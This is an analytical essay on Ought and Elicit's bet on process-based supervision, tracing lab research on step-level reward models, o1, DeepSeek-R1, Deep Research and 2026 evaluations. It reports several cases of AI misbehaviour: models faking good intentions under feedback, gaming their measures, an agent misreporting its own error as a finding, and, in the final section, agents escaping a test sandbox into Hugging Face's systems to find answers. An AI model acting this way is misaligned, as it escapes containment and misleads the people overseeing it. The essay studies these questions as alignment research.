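The danger is that the need for revenue ends up determining the mission, as Stuhlmüller partly foresaw in 2022. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, describes how revenue affects which problems the company starts with. It cannot begin with problems that lack good revenue potential, does not want to begin with problems that are unimportant in themselves, and needs a path from its first problems to the ones it ultimately cares about.

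Of these requirements, revenue is the harder one to neglect. A startup will run out of money on a date it can calculate if it ignores revenue, but it can drift away from the problems it cares about for years, always with a plausible account of how its current customers lead to the eventual goal.

Elicit also told its investors that hard-to-verify tasks are harder to sell, because organisations like to buy things with clear, measurable payoffs. This gives Elicit a commercial incentive to move away from the work for which its approach is best justified.

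Elicit's compromise so far is health economics, the work drug companies do to estimate whether a medicine is worth its price. An analyst might combine published trials, indirect comparisons with rival treatments and insurance records to estimate how much a disease costs society. Companies pay well for this work, and because its results are hard to check, it fits Ought's original interest better than simple literature search does. But Elicit acknowledged that health economics still rests on clinical and claims data in a way that the hardest decisions about geopolitics or AI do not, and that it is not the most central field for managing the arrival of advanced AI. Elicit plans to add policy and government later, and told investors that this would take a lot of money. So far, revenue has mostly determined which markets come first, and it is unclear whether the later ones will ever become a priority.

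### Three audiences for the demonstration

In October 2023, a month after the spin-out, Elicit restated the bet in a short text called *Elicit and AI Safety*. The company promised to build from bounded components and supervise the reasoning steps directly, and it described infrastructure that would eventually coordinate "millions of AI workers" on important decisions. The demonstration now had three audiences. Users would learn that they could demand transparency and control from products built on language models. Companies would learn how to meet those demands and why too much focus on outcomes is dangerous. The laboratories building large models would then support those companies and users.

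At Ought in 2022, Brady had described a different mechanism, in which other developers would see a better method and adopt it. Here the pressure starts with customers and reaches the laboratories last. This is more realistic, since Elicit was one small customer among many and had little influence over the laboratories. The laboratories would also have less to do, because they would only have to support other people's process-based products.

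That concession weakens the safety case. A researcher who demands transparency may be satisfied with a table of papers, a supporting quotation for each cell and a record of which papers the system excluded. Elicit can provide all of this with ordinary software built around someone else's model. An AI lab could support Elicit by selling it a model that follows instructions more reliably, and the quickest way to make one might be more training on outcomes. Every step of the plan could succeed while the training of the largest models stayed the same or moved further from what Ought wanted.

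Elicit expected process-based systems to dominate through a mixture of clear examples, regulation, self-regulation and argument about the merits of different approaches. Regulation had a small place in the 2022 case too, but its inclusion alongside the product here suggests that Elicit did not expect commercial self-interest to be enough. The text does not indicate which rules Elicit had in mind. A rule requiring products to show their sources would be easy to write and would not change how models are trained, whereas a limit on outcome training would restrict the laboratories directly and meet far more resistance.

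### Alignment windfalls

Brady, who had moved to Elicit, made the economic argument in February 2024. Researchers already used "alignment tax" for the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with making a system aligned rather than merely useful. Brady defined the term more precisely and added its opposite, the "alignment windfall". Both are investments that a company expects to help align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. The investment is a tax if its net effect on the company's finances over the next 3 to 12 months is negative, and a windfall if the effect is positive.

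His examples of taxes included protecting a vision model against malicious inputs, which tends to make it perform worse on ordinary ones, and keeping systems from acquiring resources or power when doing so would be profitable. His examples of windfalls were reinforcement learning from human feedback, tools for understanding how a neural network works internally, and factored cognition in work where the quality of reasoning matters.

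He pictured companies as searching a landscape of taxes and windfalls. Many startups search it at once, taking risks that a large firm would avoid, and perhaps 90% of them fail. Competition puts pressure on anything that slows a company down, so startups will try to eliminate taxes and seize windfalls. But founders can only choose among the approaches they know about. They plan a month or two ahead, and their rivals keep useful discoveries secret.

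This suggests two ways to influence them. One is to change their incentives. Regulation can make the unsafe option more expensive, and public concern can make safety a selling point, as it was for Volvo. Brady did not think the public was concerned enough for that yet. He thought AI marketing was still mostly about avoiding embarrassments like the factual error in a chatbot advertisement after which Alphabet briefly lost $100 billion in market value. The other way is to find windfalls and tell people about them, which was the job he gave Elicit. He called Elicit the best current example of a windfall.

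The picture explains why a profitable safe method might go unused, which the 2022 posts had left vague. A startup with a few months of money will not gamble on a method that nobody has shown to work, though one public success could change that. But Brady's remark about secrecy applies to Elicit as well. Ought had given away its viewer and its tutorial, but its successor had investors and competitors, and a company that finds a profitable way of building AI has a commercial reason to hide the details. Other developers learn little from a working example if they cannot see how it works.

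The definitions also depend on what a company *expects* to help with alignment, so a company that is wrong about the safety benefit still has a windfall. They also don't specify the baseline for the financial effect. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, a process-based product would earn $1 million and an outcome-based one $3 million. The first is a windfall if the baseline is doing nothing, yet a profit-seeking company would choose the second. If Brady meant a gain over the best alternative, the first is not a windfall, but then Elicit needs evidence that it beats outcome-based rivals, and the essay includes no such comparison.

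### Where safety and profit coincide

Brady based his case for Elicit on its customers, researchers who stake their reputations on what they write and so have no use for claims that merely sound plausible. He argued that, for Elicit, making the product valuable is the same work as making it truthful and transparent, so no separate team has to make it reliable afterwards.

This argument is convincing for the researchers he describes, but it requires customers who can recognise accuracy as well as want it. Suppose a customer would pay v more for a reliable answer if they could recognise one, they have a probability q of recognising it, and reliability costs the company c more per answer. The extra work is profitable if q × v > c. If v is $10 and c is $2, customers have to notice the difference more than one time in five. Someone who can click from a summary to the abstract will often notice.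 A minister who buys a thirty-year forecast probably won't, however much accuracy matters to them, so the seller can spend the $2 on better prose instead.

Visible steps can raise q, because a customer who cannot judge the forecast may still spot a bad assumption in it. This commercial argument for process should work wherever buyers have the skill and time to look, but it is weak where results are easy to check. A company that buys a programming tool cares a great deal about accuracy, but it can run the program and see whether the tests pass, so it has little reason to pay extra for readable steps. The windfall is therefore largest in work such as literature review, where customers cannot easily check the answer but can check how the system reached it.

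Outside that band, Brady's own examples show safety and profit coinciding for reasons other than accuracy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback paid for itself because a chatbot without it was a liability. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, trained only to be helpful, suggested targeted assassination to slow down AI. Brady cited an estimate that training on human feedback made up 5–20% of the cost of an earlier OpenAI model, a small price for making a model fit to sell.

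But human feedback usually scores a finished answer, and a system can earn a good score by faking good intentions, as Stuhlmüller had warned. Brady conceded in a footnote that the method was far from a complete solution and might only improve a model's appearance. His clearest example of a windfall the whole industry adopted is therefore a form of the outcome training that Ought wanted to reduce. It supports the general claim that companies adopt safety work when it is profitable, but it counts against the hope that this work will be process-based, for which the essay's only example is Elicit.

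Even that example covers only part of what Ought meant by safety. An accurate summary shows that the system reported a paper correctly, but not what the underlying model would do with more power and less supervision. Customers who want good summaries do not pay Elicit to find that out. Brady wrote that Elicit aimed to keep its component models small, which would have helped with this. A few months earlier, though, its researchers had been testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 for writing the summaries.

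Elicit's customers also want things other than accuracy. Elicit told its investors that work in health economics is to a significant degree about convincing authorities that a drug is worthwhile. A drug company wants calculations that will survive a regulator's scrutiny, so it has some use for careful, traceable reasoning, but less if that reasoning finds the drug overpriced. Elicit proposes to help regulators as well, so that each side's tools force the other to reason better. That might work, but regulators would have to buy the product and become good at using it. The safety benefit would then come from competition between two customers with opposed interests, neither of whom has to want the truth for its own sake.

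## Laboratories try step-level supervision, then train on outcomes, 2022 to 2026

By the time Brady's essay appeared in February 2024, DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a comparison of process-based and outcome-based approaches, and both had cited Ought's April 2022 post. Brady's essay made no such comparison. The two labs compared ways of grading one model's maths, which is narrower than what Ought had proposed. Within a year of the essay, the strongest new models were learning to reason from outcome rewards.

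### Grading the answer and grading the steps

Both laboratories used a language model that writes out its working line by line, and trained a reward model to grade that working. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an outcome reward model takes a question q and a complete solution x and returns p = ORM(q, x), the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model grades each step t separately and returns p_t = PRM([q, x_1 … x_(t−1)], x_t), the probability that the step is correct given the question and the steps before it.

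The two can differ on the same solution. In one of DeepMind's problems, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? A model trained only on final answers wrote the solution below, which is slightly shortened and labelled according to DeepMind's rules.

| Step | Label based on the answer | Label based on the steps |
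|---|---|---|
| Three outings with two masks each make 6 masks a day | Correct | Correct |
| There are "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Correct | Wrong |
| The answer is 12 | Correct | Wrong |

The last step is labeled wrong, even though 12 is right, because DeepMind asked people to find the first major mistake and then counted everything from that point on as wrong. An outcome reward would make the model more likely to write the nonsense about days again, because the final answer is right.

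### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school maths

Ought had credited Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind with some of the ideas in its April post. That November, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared process-based and outcome-based training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with written solutions. In the process-based version, they trained a model with 70 billion weights to imitate those solutions. In the outcome-based version, they gave the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer, repeating this for up to five rounds.

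The researchers counted wrong answers automatically. They also had people read 200 correctly answered problems per model to see how often the working contained a mistake.

| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
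| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows favour training on outcomes if only the answers matter. The final-answer error rates are close, and the outcome-trained model needed one to four tokens of human input per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution. But its working contained mistakes much more often.

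The last two rows show no advantage from labelling the steps once the model was trained against a reward model, even in the quality of the working. The figures for faulty working are noisy, though. The 3.5% in the fifth row falls to 0.5% if both raters have to agree that there is a mistake, and rises to 6.5% if one rater is enough.

Uesato and colleagues had a plausible explanation for the tie. Their outcome reward model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step is probably easier for a network than working out the answer, so a network trained to predict right answers learns to recognise sound steps. This works in maths because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. They warned that in other domains bad behaviour can improve the result, for example when a system manipulates its users and they report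 being more satisfied. Ought was worried about those domains, so a tie on school maths is only weak evidence against Ought's position.

The process reward model learned from only 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers had discarded about a fifth of their data, mostly because some annotators disagreed too often with the others. The problems were written for children, and the annotators had a reference solution. Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere, but noted that process feedback requires people to understand the task. For example, a program can optimise a chip's layout for area and power consumption, but somebody who grades its design decisions has to know how to design chips.

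### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that DeepMind had used too few step labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), they collected about 80 times as many, using models based on GPT-4 and a much harder set of problems called MATH. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. After filtering, OpenAI had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

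To get enough usable labels, OpenAI first tested labellers on 30 questions and kept only the labellers who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. It then showed them mostly solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as useful.

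A fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the reward model picked one for each problem. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities it gave for each step being correct, so one bad step could give the whole solution a low score. For example, nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 give a score of about 0.18. The solutions it picked were correct for 78.2% of the problems.

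OpenAI also tested the models on recent exam questions they could not have seen, with 100 solutions to each. The process reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8%, and a simple majority vote 61.3%. The gap between the two reward models was widest in calculus (86.7% against 68.9%) and narrowest in competition maths (53.2% against 49.1%). Because these two models had learned from different solutions, the team ran a smaller experiment that trained both kinds on identical solutions, labelled by the large process reward model instead of by people. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size.

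Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", at least in maths. Brady's later term for such a tax was a windfall. This finding was the best support Ought's general argument had received from a large laboratory. The paper also cited Ought for the claim that rewarding the reasoning directly is safer than relying on outcomes.

The experiment also tested only the picking of solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that writes them, which is a harder test because a model in training will drift towards whatever its reward model overrates. DeepMind had run that test on easier problems and found a tie. OpenAI's labellers also knew each problem's final answer, and OpenAI used the same answers to choose what to show them, so the experiment reveals little about tasks where nobody knows the answer.

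### Two meanings of process supervision

The laboratories' "process supervision" differed from Ought's proposal. They graded the steps written by a single network, which received the whole problem and all of its earlier steps as input. Feedback on any step changed the same weights that produced the others. Ought wanted systems built from separate parts with separate jobs, which developers would never optimise jointly.

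Grading one network's steps therefore does not guarantee what Stuhlmüller had called authentic reasoning, because the network could produce an answer first and write acceptable steps afterwards. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that written reasoning does not necessarily represent what happens inside the network, except in strictly modular systems.

What a step is rewarded for also matters. When DeepMind trained with its process reward model, the language model wrote 96 candidates for the next step and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Nothing that happened later affected the choice, which is close to what Ought wanted. An outcome reward model can also score an unfinished solution, but its score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so it can reward a step for its consequences.

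Researchers blurred this difference when they looked for cheaper labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several methods that derive step labels from outcomes. In one, Math-Shepherd, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often those attempts reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step might score 0.75. This requires no human labels for the steps, but it would probably give Tyrion's "2 days in a day" a high score, because almost any continuation from there reaches the right answer, 12. Math-Shepherd belongs between process and outcomes on Ought's spectrum, although researchers in the field call it process supervision.

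*Let's Verify Step by Step* is good evidence that feedback on steps helps to train a reward model for maths, but it is not evidence that a system built like Elicit could compete.

### o1, and leaving the reasoning alone

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the company trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that o1's accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for the earlier model GPT-4o.

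OpenAI did not disclose what the training rewarded. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers suspected OpenAI had used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning, and it linked this to the 2023 paper. *o1 a technical primer* suggested another explanation, that reinforcement learning had simply made the model better at searching for a solution within its own chain of thought, without a separate search algorithm. Step-level rewards may have played some part.

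Hunter Lightman, first author of the 2023 paper, worked on o1, and his recollection suggests that it broke with the earlier work. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he said that his colleagues had built various bespoke systems for maths, and that a model trained with the new method outscored all of them. He did not name the systems, though the step-graded one was presumably among them. He noticed that when the new model got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and went back to look for another approach. He had doubted that a model that predicts one token at a time would ever do this.

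OpenAI gave a safety reason for not supervising part of the process. It wanted to read the chain of thought for signs that a model was, for instance, manipulating a user, and argued that this would work only if it did not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users. Ought had wanted people to reward good steps. But once a developer rewards a model's reasoning for looking acceptable, acceptable reasoning is weaker evidence about what the model is doing. This is a serious objection to grading the steps of one large model, but a weaker one to Ought's design, in which a person can compare each part's answer with its source.

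### DeepSeek-R1 and the case against step-level reward models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without human demonstrations. It earned rewards for correct results, which a program checked by comparing final answers to maths problems with the known ones and by running code against tests. The model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

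R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. Training then compared each attempt's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1, the other twelve earn 0, and all have the correct format. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a bad step in a right solution as much as a good one.

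Training on this crude signal raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches.

Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training its second model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. An early version trained on them scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. After more training, the finished model scored 79.8%. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, and accepted a slight drop in performance because people preferred the result.

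DeepSeek had tried process reward models and dropped them, for three reasons:

- Outside neat domains, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Models' labels may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling does not scale.
- A model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model costs more computing power and complicates the work.

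DeepSeek added that its failure did not prove the approach unworkable. It found that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2023 result, which was about ranking.

The third reason applies equally to a learned model that grades only answers, and DeepSeek chose not to use learned models to grade either answers or steps in reasoning tasks. R1's success therefore supports fixed rules over learned graders as much as it supports outcomes over process. Fixed rules were easier to apply to outcomes because a short program can check a number or run some tests, while nobody had a comparable program for checking a sentence of reasoning. DeepSeek said it could not build a similarly reliable reward for tasks like writing, so for those it relied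 on human-made examples and used reinforcement learning only briefly.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives another reason, which is that rewards for each step would have kept R1 from learning to correct itself. The older datasets make this plausible. DeepMind counted everything after the first major mistake as wrong, and OpenAI's labellers stopped at that point. A model trained on such labels would get no credit for noticing an error and recovering, the behaviour that had so impressed Lightman. But a different labelling rule could reward recovery, so the argument counts more against those datasets than against step-level feedback in general.

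### Deep Research and the hand-built workflow

After school maths, OpenAI next used the method for a product much closer to Elicit's business. In February 2025 it released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes training the agent end to end with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks, using the methods behind o1. Lightman was among the contributors.

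OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how the model learned to search, click, scroll and read files by practising on new sets of research tasks. Some tasks had known answers, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. Another reasoning model graded each response against the answer or the rubric. Training on these grades shaped how Deep Research browsed, whereas the best version of WebGPT had used an outcome score only to choose among finished answers.

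Elicit's 2022 workflow searched its database only once per question. If one of the papers it found on creatine and cognition had used the term "working memory", a person would have searched again with that term. Elicit's program could do so only if an engineer had planned for it in advance. Isa Fulford, who helped lead the research at OpenAI, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* that she did not think anyone could write a program of model calls as flexible as what the model had learned, because each step depends on what the previous one found.

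Her colleague Josh Tobin had tried the other design at a startup, where people laid out a graph of operations and language models made the decisions at some of its points. He said that this produced prototypes quickly but broke down in real use because the designers could not foresee every situation. The models also made poor decisions because nobody had trained them for those particular decisions. He concluded that "you get what you optimize for", so a developer should optimise directly for the result. Ought would have agreed with the quoted statement but taken it as a warning against optimising for results.

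The published scores do not show whether Tobin was right about the cause. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects, Deep Research got 26.6% and o1 got 9.1%. But Deep Research could browse the web and run code during the test, so its extra training accounts for only part of the difference. On GAIA, a set of practical questions that often require browsing and other tools, Deep Research got 67.4%, against 63.6% for the previous best system. Neither result compares an end-to-end agent with a hand-built workflow around the same model. Fulford gave part of the credit to o3, the underlying reasoning model. The remaining evidence is testimony from people with a product to promote, although Tobin's account is more credible because he was describing his own failure.

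Fulford also conceded that a hand-built design made sense for a specific and predictable workflow, and Tobin advised keeping firm rules, such as a ban on touching a certain database, in human-written code. Systematic reviewing is unusually predictable for research work, because reviewers are supposed to ask the same questions of every paper. In the 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Byun said customers needed paper number 9,999 to go through the same process as paper number 5. An agent that changes its approach as it learns is badly suited to that.

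TWIML AI's *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025) covers OpenAI's wider shift from simple workflows to models trained by reinforcement learning, which recover more easily when something goes wrong partway through a task. Other developers moved in the same direction. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) contrasts systems that give agents fixed roles in a static workflow with a single agent that decides its own next action. Its developers trained open models with reinforcement learning on entirely synthetic data. The best model scored 28.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, seven months after OpenAI's 26.6%, though the two tests may have differed in detail.

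A rubric splits the grading of a report into several small questions. For a report on creatine, these might be whether it gives the doses, separates vegetarians from meat eaters and cites a trial for each effect. Ought had broken up the judging of answers in much the same way in 2019. By 2022 it also wanted to supervise how answers were produced, and a grader whose rubric covers only the finished report cannot tell whether the model read the trials it cites.

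### Step-level supervision in 2026

The leading laboratories publish too little about their training for outsiders to calculate what share of it now uses process feedback. Published research suggests that the share is small for general-purpose models and larger for a few specialised tasks.

An agent's steps are difficult to grade because a single action, such as opening one web page before another, often isn't clearly right or wrong in the way a line of algebra is. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers of process reward models for agents have to estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome. These estimates have the same problem as Math-Shepherd's labels. The paper also criticises learned step graders for being opaque and open to gaming, much as DeepSeek had.

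Even in maths, these reward models have generalised poorly. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

Step grading is also used to test models. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) scores the reasoning in models' solutions with a small grader trained on the judgements of a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, which was given the correct answer when it judged the steps. Most sources of step labels have depended on a known answer in some way, as the table shows.

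| Work | What judges a step | Role of the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | People | They see a reference solution |
| Lightman and colleagues | People | They see the final answer |
| Math-Shepherd | Repeated attempts to finish the solution | The label measures how often they reach it |
| *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* | A stronger model | The model sees the final answer |
| *LeanPRM* | A proof checker | None |
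| *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | Ordinary software | None |

The last two rows are the most promising for step-level supervision because they rely on neither learned judges nor known answers. LeanPRM labels steps using Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line, then uses those labels to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary English. This is useful for open-ended proofs, which have no final number to compare with an answer key and so can only be graded on their steps. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, each operation declares the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns, and software checks that it complies.

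The point of Ought's version was that a person could understand each step, and neither method requires this. The methods also don't work for the tasks Ought cared about most. A computer can verify that one line of a proof follows from another, or that an operation returned a list of dates, but it has no comparable test for whether a trial's participants are similar enough to a particular patient, or whether a forecast gives too much weight to one precedent.

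Process-based methods have lasted better in the software around the models than in their training. Stuhlmüller said on The Cognitive Revolution that the model companies were moving a little in Elicit's direction. He mentioned a workflow feature that he thought Anthropic had recently launched, though he had not followed it closely. He described such features as attempts to patch, in the surrounding software, a problem that outcome training had left in the models. He still considered it an open question how much of the solution would come from better checks on outputs and how much from checks on the process.

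## What outcome training did to hard-to-check work and to honesty

In 2022 Ought forecast that outcome-based systems would improve fastest at tasks with quick, reliable feedback and lag on the rest, and that the more capable systems would game the measures used to train them. By December 2026, more than two years after OpenAI announced o1, there was evidence on both forecasts.

### Mathematics and office work

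On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

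Three days before the proof appeared, the research group Epoch AI published much less flattering results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have helped much.

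An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, shows the same contrast more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) puts the model at 65% on Epoch's work in October. In one pilot experiment, it set the limit on other models' output length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. No proof checker or test suite would have caught that mistake, because the program ran and only the interpretation was wrong.

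The October results also varied with how clearly defined the task was. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style but drew a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

A theorem and a chart differ in more than checkability, though. Office work often requires gathering context from scattered material, which is itself hard. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and data files, in which the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Some of those failures may have come more from not finding the right file than from misjudging its contents. The proof was also a single success with an expert involved, whereas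 Epoch averaged over every task it gave the models.

In April 2026 Elicit told its investors that AI was making much more progress on tasks that were easy to verify and needed no new ideas. For example, someone looking for security flaws in a large codebase can test each suspected flaw, and someone copying software can compare its outputs with the original's. Elicit thought that Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model, made things up much less than earlier models but was still weak at calibration (knowing how confident to be), at telling correlation from causation, and at predicting which strategies would work when it couldn't easily check. Elicit expected the next generation to be somewhat better, more because of larger initial training runs than because of reinforcement learning.

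The part of this diagnosis about new ideas has looked weaker since November, because a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years probably needed new ideas. The part about verification, which Ought had forecast, has held up better.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model was better than human experts at deciding which experiment to run next. One might expect outcome-trained models to be bad at this task, since nobody can grade the choice until the result is in.

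They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. This kept programming skill out of the comparison. They also recruited 24 experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, at least two per problem, and kept the best expert attempt on each. Every attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The measure was

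compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / model's computing hours

for reaching the same score. An expert who needs 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10 gives the model a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

This is good evidence against the idea that outcome-trained models lack judgement in general. It is weaker evidence against Ought's forecast, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that were easy to verify. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, so a model could learn from each experiment before it proposed the next.

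The models did worse than the experts on work that the score could not guide. The experts who made the strongest attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real. Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented methods in 540 of the models' submissions, or in the experts' submissions, so this does not distinguish the models from people.

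The most useful part of the study for Ought's forecast is a small experiment in which the researchers hid the score from two models. On four of the problems, they told the models that somebody would grade the final result but not how, and took away the data and scoring program the models would normally have used to check their progress.

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden | Share kept |
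|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |

Hiding the score cut both multipliers by at least half, though with only four problems neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score, so the third column understates how well the models would compare with people who couldn't see it either. But comparing the columns is much cleaner than comparing a theorem with a chart, because the problems were otherwise the same.

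Choosing a problem is harder to check than choosing an experiment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% for another researcher. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with what researchers in four fields went on to publish. The agents fell well short, mainly because they had trouble turning a promising direction into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued.

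Both studies use human choices as the standard, so a model with better taste than the researchers would also score badly. Tests of Ought's first forecast generally have this problem, because when no outcome is available, the only standard is usually somebody's opinion.

### Whether the gap is closing

Models are improving quickly at work that is hard to grade automatically. The Remote Labor Index tests them on commissioned projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* counts a project as automated if the model's result was judged at least as good as the professional's. The best model's share of projects automated rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). Epoch has dropped one simple charting task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it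 right on the first try.

This progress does not show that the gap is closing, since models have also improved at tasks that are easy to check. Between Epoch's October and November rounds, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points, but OpenAI's stayed at 65% even though its general benchmark results had improved. The rounds may not be fully comparable, and a month is a short time. Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or made-up facts. That makes the remaining gap harder to describe, and probably harder for a customer to notice.

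The hidden-score experiment suggests that hiding the score lowers the multiplier by a roughly constant proportion. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0, the multiplier rose about eightfold with the score visible and about ninefold with it hidden. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. If hiding the score halves the multiplier, the loss equals about three months of progress.

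A three-month delay would be a much smaller problem than the one Ought described. But even the hidden-score problems had a right answer that a computer could calculate within minutes, and models trained on similar problems could guess how their answers would be graded. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the missing one. Nobody can build a quick test for a thirty-year forecast, so the delay for such tasks could be far longer. Ought's first forecast was therefore right about the direction, but the 2026 evidence does not establish how large the effect is on the tasks that worried Ought most.

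### Cheating on the test

The second forecast came true sooner. In 2022 Ought thought AI systems were not yet good at gaming their measures. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, trying to get a good result on a cybersecurity test, broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the case. Ought had expected roughly this behaviour, but on a larger scale.

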